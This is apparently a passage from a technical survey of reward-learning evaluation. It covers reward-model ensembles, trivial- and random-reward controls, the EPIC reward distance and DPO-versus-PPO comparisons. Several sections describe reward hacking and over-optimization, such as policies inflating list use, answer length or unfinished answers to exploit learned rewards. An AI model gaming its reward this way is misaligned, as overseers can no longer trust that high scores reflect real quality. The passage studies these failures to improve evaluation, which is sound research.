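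Offsets between prompts cause a subtler problem. Subtracting 3 from both of member 1's scores changes neither its preference nor the 0.3-point gap between the means. But member 1's scores are now the lowest for both answers, so B has the higher minimum and also the higher variance-penalized score. Normalizing over a whole dataset does not remove such offsets. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with them by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

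### The choices in the 2017 code

Christiano and colleagues used three reward models, normalized each one separately and averaged the results. They scaled the final reward to a standard deviation of 1 on simulated robots and 0.05 on Atari games. With 0.05, they could keep the learning rate and exploration bonus that worked with the games' real rewards, and they noted that changing those two settings instead would have been equivalent. Someone who copied the settings but used a standard deviation of 1 would make the reward 20 times as large relative to the exploration bonus.

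The code also held out about 37% of the comparisons for each reward model and used them to adjust a penalty on the network's weights, keeping the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels. When all the labels came from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

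The program also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It generated ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed those on which the reward models disagreed most. The "no ensemble" ablation therefore changed two things at once, because with only one reward model the program could not measure disagreement and had to pick pairs at random. It should be compared with a separate ablation that kept all three models but also picked pairs at random. The paper plots both, with five runs per robot task and three per game, but its text reports only that choosing pairs by disagreement hurt performance on some tasks.

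### Do ensembles prevent over-optimization?

Later work examined over-optimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied it using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, that differed only in their random seeds.

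They optimized against these models in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* responses, here up to 12,500, and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model, though this percentage has no clear meaning because a reward has no natural zero. The win rates are easier to interpret. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalized score each beat the single models in about 58% of comparisons. The gold score fell at high *n* only for the mean and the single models.

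The other optimization method was PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or variance-penalized score reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and performance suffered. Coste and colleagues tried several penalties for every method and compared each method at its best. The variance-penalized ensemble won about 63% of these comparisons with single models.

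Scale cannot explain the best-of-*n* result for the mean, because multiplying all the scores by a positive constant never changes which response ranks first. Scale is also unlikely to explain the PPO result, because the penalties were tuned. Neither comparison controls for the ensemble's use of five times as much computation.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes and fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They built one kind of ensemble from models with different pretraining seeds and another from models that shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the largest models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons (71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8).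 But when two of them scored the same 16 summaries, they gave the top score to the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they did not.

Ensembles helped more when their reward models were more diverse. With best-of-64 sampling and the largest reward models, summaries beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90.0% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was an even larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. A different language model, not trained on those data, also ranked the separately pretrained ensemble first on this task.

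Some errors persisted with every ensemble. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses did. Summaries also doubled in length. Averaging the members' scores did not help because all the members had learned to reward these features.

### Why more members cannot fix a shared error

The theory published in 2026 agrees with this result. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula. If each of $J$ members has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two members is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

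$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big)$$

With ρ = 0.5, five members are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2. Disagreement between members reveals only the errors they do not share. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to detect a shared error from the scores alone. For example, if every member overrates long answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly like those of an accurate ensemble whose users prefer long answers. A variance penalty therefore does nothing to correct that error, and detecting it requires an outside measure of quality.

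Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a matching result for RLHF. If the ensemble members' errors are independent and average out to zero, the policy trained on the members' mean reward approaches the policy for the true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√*n* for *n* members. If the errors share a bias, the policy converges to the optimal policy for the biased reward. They did not test ensembles experimentally, but their theorem explains what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

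### Separating the idea from the ensemble

Suppose a new preference-learning method uses five reward models and its baseline uses one. The new method then uses five times as much reward-model computation. Its reward is also smoother, because averaging cancels some of the members' separate errors, and usually has a smaller scale. If each member's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation between members is 0.5, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.77. At equal β, this is like raising β by 29% for the new method alone. The new method might then resist over-optimization only because its penalty is stronger relative to its reward.

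Tuning β can remove much of an ensemble's apparent advantage. Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarization policies at several penalties, and their larger evaluator gave these average rewards (the ensembles are means of five separately pretrained models):

| β | One small model | Five small models | One medium model | Five medium models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −0.82 | 1.43 | 2.04 |
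| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.34 | 1.51 | 1.85 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.37 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.39 | −0.38 |

At β = 0.01, the ensemble of small models leads by almost a full point, but the lead shrinks to 0.05 when each is at its best β. For medium models, a lead of about 0.5 remains after the same tuning, so scale and penalty strength probably do not account for it.

Computation is a stronger rival explanation. The same study makes a rough check possible, because five smaller models have more parameters in total than one model of the next size up. These are the best-of-*n* win rates against the starting policy, again with separately pretrained ensembles and the mean score:

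| Reward model | Total parameters | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| One medium | 0.77 billion | 79.2% | 75.9% |
| Five medium | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| One large | 3 billion | 85.3% | 77.9% |

The single larger model is clearly better in one comparison, roughly equal in two and slightly worse in one. On these tasks, using the computation for one bigger model could therefore provide most of the benefit of an ensemble. Coste and colleagues reply that a bigger pretrained model may not be available, while fine-tuning several copies of an existing one takes little computation. That is a good practical reason to use an ensemble, though the stronger ensembles in this table needed five pretraining runs.

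To test a new method, researchers should run both it and the baseline with the same ensemble, including the same members, normalization and combining rule, and then run both with a single reward model. Comparing these four combinations separates the effect of the method from the effect of the ensemble. Researchers should rescale every combined reward to the same standard deviation on the same set of responses, and tune β separately for each combination. To support a claim about the ensemble itself, they also need to run a single larger reward model that uses the same total computation as the ensemble.

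Plotting reward against KL is a useful alternative to choosing one β if every paper measures KL the same way. Coste and colleagues estimated KL for PPO as the average of half the squared log-ratio between the trained and initial policies, which is close to the true KL only when the policies are similar. If the ratio covers whole responses, as in their formula, a reported value of 150 means the true KL is at most about 17.

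## Does the benchmark score depend on the learned reward at all?

On Hopper, an agent with a constant discriminator got a third of the way to the expert's return without learning from the expert. Researchers can run the same kind of control for any reward learner by replacing the learned reward with zero, a constant or random noise and retraining the policy with everything else unchanged. If the score collapses, the task needs an informative reward, and a high score is evidence that a method learned one. If the score hardly changes, it came from the data, the optimizer or the rule for ending episodes, and the benchmark cannot rank reward learners. If the score drops partway, only the part of the original score above the control's is evidence about the reward.

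Replacing the learned reward with a positive constant can introduce episode-length bias, which using zero avoids. The strictest test uses the true reward with its sign reversed, because an agent that still does well is clearly not following the reward it was given.

### Datasets that barely need a reward

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, without further access to the environment. In the preference-learning version, people compare recorded clips, a reward model labels every step, and the optimizer learns from the labelled recordings. Before testing a method of this kind, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran the control on 17 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection. These are some of the average returns over three seeds:

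| Dataset | True reward | Average reward at every step | Zero at every step | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Traffic merging, random data | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 468 | 511 | 493 | −286 |
| Hopper, medium data | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, random data | 123 | 130 | 29 | 18 |

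The maze task needs a reward because its recordings show a ball travelling to randomly chosen places, and only the reward identifies the goal. On most of the robot datasets, a trivial reward did about as well as the true one.

The optimizer explains part of this. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected:

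$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\,\exp(A(s,a)/\tau)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage and $\tau$ controls how strongly it affects the weight. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so AWR becomes behavioural cloning, as Shin and colleagues point out. The zero column therefore shows the score from behavioural cloning alone. Even with the true reward, AWR scored much lower on HalfCheetah's expert data than on its medium data. The tie on the expert data may therefore be due as much to the optimizer learning badly as to the reward being unnecessary on that dataset.

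On Hopper's random data, the constant reward scored 130 and a zero reward scored 29. The average reward in that data is positive, so the constant reward probably acted as a survival bonus. On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, the two rewards scored about the same.

Shin and colleagues kept five datasets on which trivial rewards lost at least 20% by their measure. The two mazes and the traffic task pass this threshold easily. HalfCheetah's random data barely reaches it, and a kitchen task qualifies even though the true reward and a reward of zero both score 0.3 after rounding.

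They also tested their method on the datasets that failed the control. On HalfCheetah's expert data, they compared five ways of choosing which clips to show the labeller, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. The scores ranged from 86 to 176, while the constant reward would score about 106. A paper that used only this dataset could have reported a large win for the selection method that scored 176, without any evidence that its learned reward was more accurate.

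### Why offline agents succeed with the wrong reward

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) ran the control with about 16,000 agents. They trained five offline algorithms with zero, random and sign-reversed rewards on 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, two of the algorithms did well with all three rewards, and in a few cases they did better than when trained on the true reward.

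Li and colleagues trace this to pessimism combined with a bias in the data. An offline program cannot find out what an unrecorded action would do, so most offline algorithms assume that it would turn out badly. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{while staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

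where $\tilde r$ is whatever reward the program received, right or wrong. If every policy that stays within the data is a good one, $\tilde r$ hardly matters.

Many datasets come close to this condition because their recordings rarely show failure, or stop when it happens. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall. A policy that must stay within the data indefinitely therefore has to keep the robot upright. Li and colleagues call this incentive a survival instinct. Behavioural cloning lacks it, because it copies each recorded action regardless of whether it leads to a fall ten steps later.

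The explanation also predicts where wrong rewards should fail. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so survival is no guide to quality, and in most cases wrong rewards did no better there than behavioural cloning. Wrong rewards did worse than the true reward on Hopper and Walker data recorded from many different policies, where an agent can stay within the data in many ways. Researchers also need to repeat the control for each optimizer, because results depend on the algorithm. Conservative Q-learning, a popular offline method, failed almost completely on Walker with wrong rewards.

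The comparison with the true reward is complicated because, for the wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker, Li and colleagues removed the steps that marked an episode's end. Had they kept these steps, episode-length bias would have made falling attractive under the sign-reversed reward. The removal therefore helped the wrong-reward agents, although Li and colleagues also tested its effect under the true reward.

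They propose a score for how much a dataset helps an agent that has the wrong reward:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}})}$$

$J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns of agents trained on the three wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three agents gets 80, the score is 5. If that agent gets 0, the score is 1. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used the same three wrong rewards to check its datasets, on the grounds that a dataset is unsuitable for preference learning if agents trained on wrong rewards do well on it.

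### Random rewards that improve mathematics scores

Language models provided a more surprising case. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and pays 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward comes from an answer key instead of human judgements, but the control works in the same way. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and five different rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, started at 49.4% and rose by:

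| The response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matches the most common of 64 earlier answers by the model | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A new reward that gained 20 points on this model would therefore have done no better than a random one. The effect was much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended, where rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Random or wrong rewards mostly left the scores of Llama and OLMo2 models unchanged or lowered them, though correct rewards clearly helped OLMo2. Shao and colleagues also tested two published training methods, one that uses majority votes as labels and one that trains on a single example.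 Both worked well on Qwen models but often did not help other models.

Part of the gain comes from a weak baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 90%. Forcing responses to begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat template sharply lowers the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score the model had without the template.

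Researchers disagree about why random rewards push the model in a consistent direction. Under GRPO's normalization, random rewards cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the push to clipping, which stops an update once it has changed a token's probability by more than a set proportion, usually 20%. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with probability 0.85 never reaches the upper limit because a 20% increase would take it above 1, while a token at 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6. Clipping may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write.

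Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found evidence against this. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is less convincing than the runs, because the unclipped part averages out to roughly zero, while a small but consistent correction could accumulate. Shao and colleagues had reported that performance in runs without clipping rises or falls by chance, so a few runs are not conclusive.

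Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any problem in a benchmark released later. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards brought steady gains and random ones did not. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* supports this account by analyzing the model's internal activity and tracing the gains to a circuit that retrieves memorized solutions.

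The evidence for memorization is strong, but memorization does not explain every case. Chen and colleagues saw gains in a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning but none in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and they conclude that contamination is not responsible. But they also report that the Llama model's base and the model that supplied the reasoning were both contaminated, and Shao and colleagues had seen the small Qwen model improve, though slowly.

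*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, using newly generated arithmetic word problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in training. One version, from early in the final training stage, which used higher-quality data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%. Memorized answers cannot explain these gains because the problems were new. But across the 12 versions from that stage, each version's average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and only three gained more than 10 points.

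Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. This suggests that training can strengthen a way of responding that the model already has, even when neither the questions nor the rewards contain mathematics.

No single mechanism explains all these results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that the earlier studies used different prompts, clipping and models, so their disagreement has the same confounders as the comparisons they examine. The results also don't show that wrong labels are harmless. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that claim and reports that newer stabilization techniques did not beat plain GRPO on truly noisy data. The practical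 conclusion, which is better supported than any of the explanations, is that a new reward needs a random-reward control on the same model, with several seeds, and a test on other model families.

### Measuring the reward directly

The control can reveal that a score does not depend on the learned reward, but passing it does not show that the reward is correct. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a reward model in a small grid world that had learned a different rule from the true one. Adding a second goal block badly distorted the model's outputs, but it still produced a good policy. Many rewards lead to the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another, so the return measured in the first environment cannot be used to distinguish them.

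One alternative is to compare the learned reward with the true one directly. EPIC, a distance introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first has to remove differences that do not affect the best policy. The main one is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Over a whole episode these additions largely cancel, so they change the reward's appearance but not which behaviour is best. EPIC's canonicalization step replaces each reward $R$ with

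$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping have the same canonical form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

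The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Doubling a reward does not change the distance, because correlation does not depend on scale. In the original experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in new environments.

EPIC requires the true reward, which most real tasks lack. Canonicalization also pairs states with randomly drawn next states, so it can evaluate the learned reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot going from lying down to running in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that a learned reward is unreliable on such transitions because it was never trained on them, and proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*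 (2025) reports that EPIC also does poorly when the sample covers few of the possible transitions.

EPIC also cannot detect episode-length bias unless the sample includes absorbing states. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the canonical form unchanged, so EPIC treats the original and shifted rewards as equivalent.

A small EPIC distance guarantees little loss for an optimal policy, but a large distance need not mean a large loss. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances with guarantees in both directions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that without a guarantee that large distances mean large losses, a distance can be large even for a reward that would cause hardly any harm. These guarantees concern the worst case, however, which may never occur in a benchmark.

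### Training a fresh policy

A more practical test is to freeze the learned reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. In online preference learning, the reward model and policy develop together, so the reward only has to be right about behaviour the policy is currently trying. A new policy starts with different mistakes. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) showed that learned rewards can fail this test, and that how badly they fail can depend on the reward model's design and the mix of training data. Two methods with equal returns may therefore have learned rewards of very different quality.

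Retraining needs no canonicalization, but its outcome depends on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on its repaired rewards and got nearly optimal results in three environments. In one of them, a simulation of blood-sugar control, the policy deteriorated when training continued for much longer than it had during reward learning. The paper recommends using the same number of steps in both phases. That is sensible for a user, but an evaluator who does so will miss failures that appear only with longer training.

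Retraining a new agent on the learned reward is also subject to every confounder in the optimizer. A constant reward works just as well on a fresh Hopper agent, so the trivial-reward control is still needed. Retraining is a poor test of GAIL because its discriminator contains little information about the reward once imitation succeeds.

### Does it matter why a method works?

A practitioner could reply that a good policy is useful whatever produced it. Li and colleagues make a version of this argument, calling offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are favourably biased. Where a good reward is hard to obtain, it may be easier to collect safe, competent recordings and rely on pessimism. In one experiment, they deleted all the unsafe steps from a dataset and ran ordinary offline algorithms on the rest, with results comparable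 to those of the best specialized safety methods.

This is a good reason to use such a system, but it does not support a claim that one reward learner is better than another. If the score came from the data, the older method would have benefited from them too. The distinction also matters to users whose goal differs from the one behind the recordings. Shin and colleagues built a test for this from 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached. They used preferences to train three policies from these recordings, one to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise and one to spin it counter-clockwise, and no single trivial reward could produce all three.

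## Did DPO beat PPO, or only weak implementations of PPO?

DPO became popular partly because its 2023 paper reported that, with almost no tuning, it matched or outperformed RLHF with PPO. The PPO baselines behind that result varied in quality. In 2024, two teams built stronger baselines and found that PPO outperformed DPO, but a large comparison in 2025 again found that DPO did better.

### How the first comparisons built PPO

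Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. In the first, a language model continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the text was. They ran both a public library's version of PPO and one with normalized rewards and more tuning. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores and DPO trained only on comparisons derived from them.

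That result may be due to the PPO implementation rather than to PPO itself. At a given KL divergence, no policy can get more true reward than the optimal policy for that reward, so PPO trained on the true reward should have done at least as well as DPO. It did worse, so its training stopped before reaching the optimum. Either PPO is hard to optimize on this task or the implementation was weak, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

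The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, and both methods started from the same model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, each at its best sampling temperature (which controls how random the word choice is). In direct comparisons, people chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's β, so DPO may have had room to improve.

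For the third task, dialogue, "Direct Preference Optimization" used a PPO model that others had trained, but found no prompt or temperature at which that model beat a pretrained 2.8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning. The paper therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. This substitute is reasonable, but the dialogue results contain no working PPO baseline.

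### What a working PPO program contains

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarizing Reddit posts. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists 25 details they had to decide in the process, several of which concern how an answer ends.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a special end-of-text token marks the end of an answer. Programs also add padding tokens to make all the texts in a batch the same length, and many use the end-of-text token for this. Since training ignores padding, it then also ignores the tokens that mark real endings, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoid this by using a separate padding token.

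An answer without an end-of-text token also has no valid reward, because the reward model learns to score a text only at that token. Its outputs at earlier tokens are meaningless. In one example they were almost all negative, some below −7, before the valid score of 0.65 at the end. If an answer reaches the length limit (here 53 tokens) without an end-of-text token, the program discards the reward model's output and assigns −1. Huang and colleagues inferred this penalty from the behaviour of OpenAI's released model and from older code. The penalty makes the reward well defined and pushes the policy towards answers that fit within the limit.

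The penalty for an unfinished answer resembles the reward for an absorbing state in imitation learning. In both cases, a programmer chooses a number for one kind of ending, and its effect depends on where zero falls on the scale of the other rewards. Huang and colleagues shift the reward model's scores so that human summaries average 0, which makes an unfinished answer only slightly worse than a typical human summary. One complete summary from their supervised starting model scored −3.4 under the largest reward model, so a policy that writes similar summaries would score higher by leaving them unfinished. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used a penalty of −10, so a policy is much less likely to gain this way. None of the five earlier open projects they examined had such a penalty.

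PPO's value network, which predicts the final reward from a partial answer, starts as a copy of the reward model. This gives the policy better updates early in training, when an untrained value network's predictions would be mostly noise. Only one of the five earlier projects initialized the value network this way.

The KL penalty enters through the reward. If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the last position, the reward for each token is

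$$r_t=-\beta\big(\log\pi(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big)+\begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The value network therefore has to predict future KL costs as well as the final score. Huang and colleagues also switch off dropout, because it makes the same token's probability vary from one calculation to the next. That would corrupt both the KL penalty and the probability ratios that PPO uses to limit its updates.

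They also ran PPO with and without per-batch reward whitening. Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter, but among summaries of similar length the two versions did about equally well. The overall win rate alone would have made whitening look harmful, when its main effect was on length.

Huang and colleagues' PPO implementation worked well at larger sizes. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four seeds per size and the same learning rate for all. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time, and the two larger sizes outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. At the smallest size, two of the four runs over-optimized the reward model. They scored higher on the training objective than the other two, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and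 some of the text had no spaces between words. The smallest reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a better optimizer would not have fixed those runs.

These results show that PPO can work without a new search over learning rates, though most of the other settings came from OpenAI, which had run such searches. They don't show that PPO beats DPO. Huang and colleagues did compare DPO's implicit reward with the separate reward model, using the same data in the same order. The implicit reward predicted human choices in held-out comparisons less accurately at every model size and seed. But DPO used the reward model's learning rate and a single β, so tuning might have narrowed the gap.

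### Three changes that reversed a result

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) started with a basic PPO implementation and added three changes in sequence. They first added advantage normalization, then increased the batch size from 64 to 512 responses. Finally, they made the reference policy a slow moving average of the trained policy, so that the KL penalty did not tie the trained policy to its starting point. They also ran an iterated form of DPO, which trains on the model's own new responses, labelled by a reward model or program tests.

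| | Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | Programming, introductory | Programming, competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.611 | – | – |

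The programming columns show the percentage of problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts. On the introductory problems, basic PPO scores 16 points below iterated DPO, while PPO with all three changes scores 10 points above it. A researcher could have published either result as a comparison of PPO with DPO.

The three changes hardly mattered on dialogue, where even basic PPO beat both forms of DPO. Their absence is therefore unlikely to explain why the downloaded dialogue model did so badly in 2023. PPO's lead over ordinary DPO was less clear when GPT-4 compared their answers directly. PPO won on 42 of 100 prompts, DPO won on 30, and the rest were ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five.

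Some of Xu and colleagues' DPO baselines look as weak as the PPO baselines they criticize. On a harder set of programming contests, DPO solved 0% of the problems, while its supervised starting model solved 15.2% and PPO 22.4%. DPO's output included a lot of meaningless code, which suggests a failed run. For the main results, Xu and colleagues searched over DPO's batch size but kept its β and learning rate fixed. On the programming tasks, they trained PPO for 16 passes through the data and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems, but they trained DPO for only one pass because it deteriorated. PPO's reward on these tasks also came directly from running the programs against tests. The programming results are therefore better evidence of how well PPO optimizes a nearly perfect reward than of how well it learns from human preferences.

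DPO's results also depended heavily on the supervised training done beforehand. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solved 0.24% of the first set of programming problems when the reference policy was the pretrained model, and 12.8% when the reference policy had first been through supervised training on similar solutions. The same change raised PPO's score only from 13.8% to 15.1%. On a safety dataset, extra supervised training of the starting model raised the share of safe answers under DPO from 55% to 72%, while the share under PPO was above 99% with or without it.

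Xu and colleagues offered a theoretical reason for DPO's failures. In their example, the comparisons cover only two of three possible responses. DPO can put 90% of the probability on the third response without increasing its loss, but RLHF cannot, because the reference policy gives that response zero probability. Real language models give every response some probability, and in that case the proof no longer shows a difference between the methods. DPO's derivation implies that any policy it can reach is also the best policy for some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well. A more convincing explanation, which Xu and colleagues also give, is that PPO samples new responses during training and the KL penalty acts on them directly. DPO trains only on the responses in its dataset, so nothing directly limits how the probabilities of other responses change.

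### A smaller lead when the data match

Ivison and colleagues ran the more careful comparison. They started both methods from Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, trained them on the same five datasets of labelled comparisons and tested them on 11 benchmarks. They tuned both in pilot experiments, trying three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL weights and several batch sizes for PPO. PPO had the higher average score with every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points. It did better on programming, reasoning and safety but trailed by 2.5 points on truthfulness.

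The study was designed to rank four ingredients of preference learning, and the algorithm came second:

| Ingredient | What changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | 14 datasets, all with DPO | From 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, same data | +0.7 on average, +1.2 on the best dataset |
| Reward model | 13 to 70 billion parameters | +0.6 |
| Training prompts | More mathematics and programming | −0.4 |

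The order of the rows depends on the options compared in each, since a worse dataset or a smaller reward model would have widened that row's range. But the gap between the first row and the others is large. If two papers train DPO and PPO on different preference data, the data could easily affect the results more than the choice of algorithm does.

PPO's lead is also close in size to the gap between two scores the study reports for the same standard PPO configuration, 62.2 and 61.7. If that gap is variation between runs, a lead of 0.7 on one dataset cannot establish that PPO is better, though leads on five datasets are better evidence.

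A setting meant only to save time removed most of PPO's lead over DPO. Ivison and colleagues cut PPO's training from 60 hours to 12 by generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64, while still updating the policy on 64 at a time, so the later updates in each round used responses from a slightly outdated policy. PPO's average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, compared with 61.0 for DPO on the same data. Xu and colleagues got better results with larger batches, but in their program each update also used more responses. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, though someone who applied one program's advice about "batch size" to the other might get the opposite effect.

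### A line of code that changes how long answers get

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found another fault, which affects both PPO's successor GRPO and much of the open code for PPO. In theory, PPO sums the loss over all the tokens in a response, but the popular open implementations they examined all divided that sum by the response's length.

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, dividing by its length leaves a penalty of 0.01 per token when it is 100 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Correct answers are also reinforced more strongly per token when they are short. Over many updates, the policy drifts towards long wrong answers and short correct ones.

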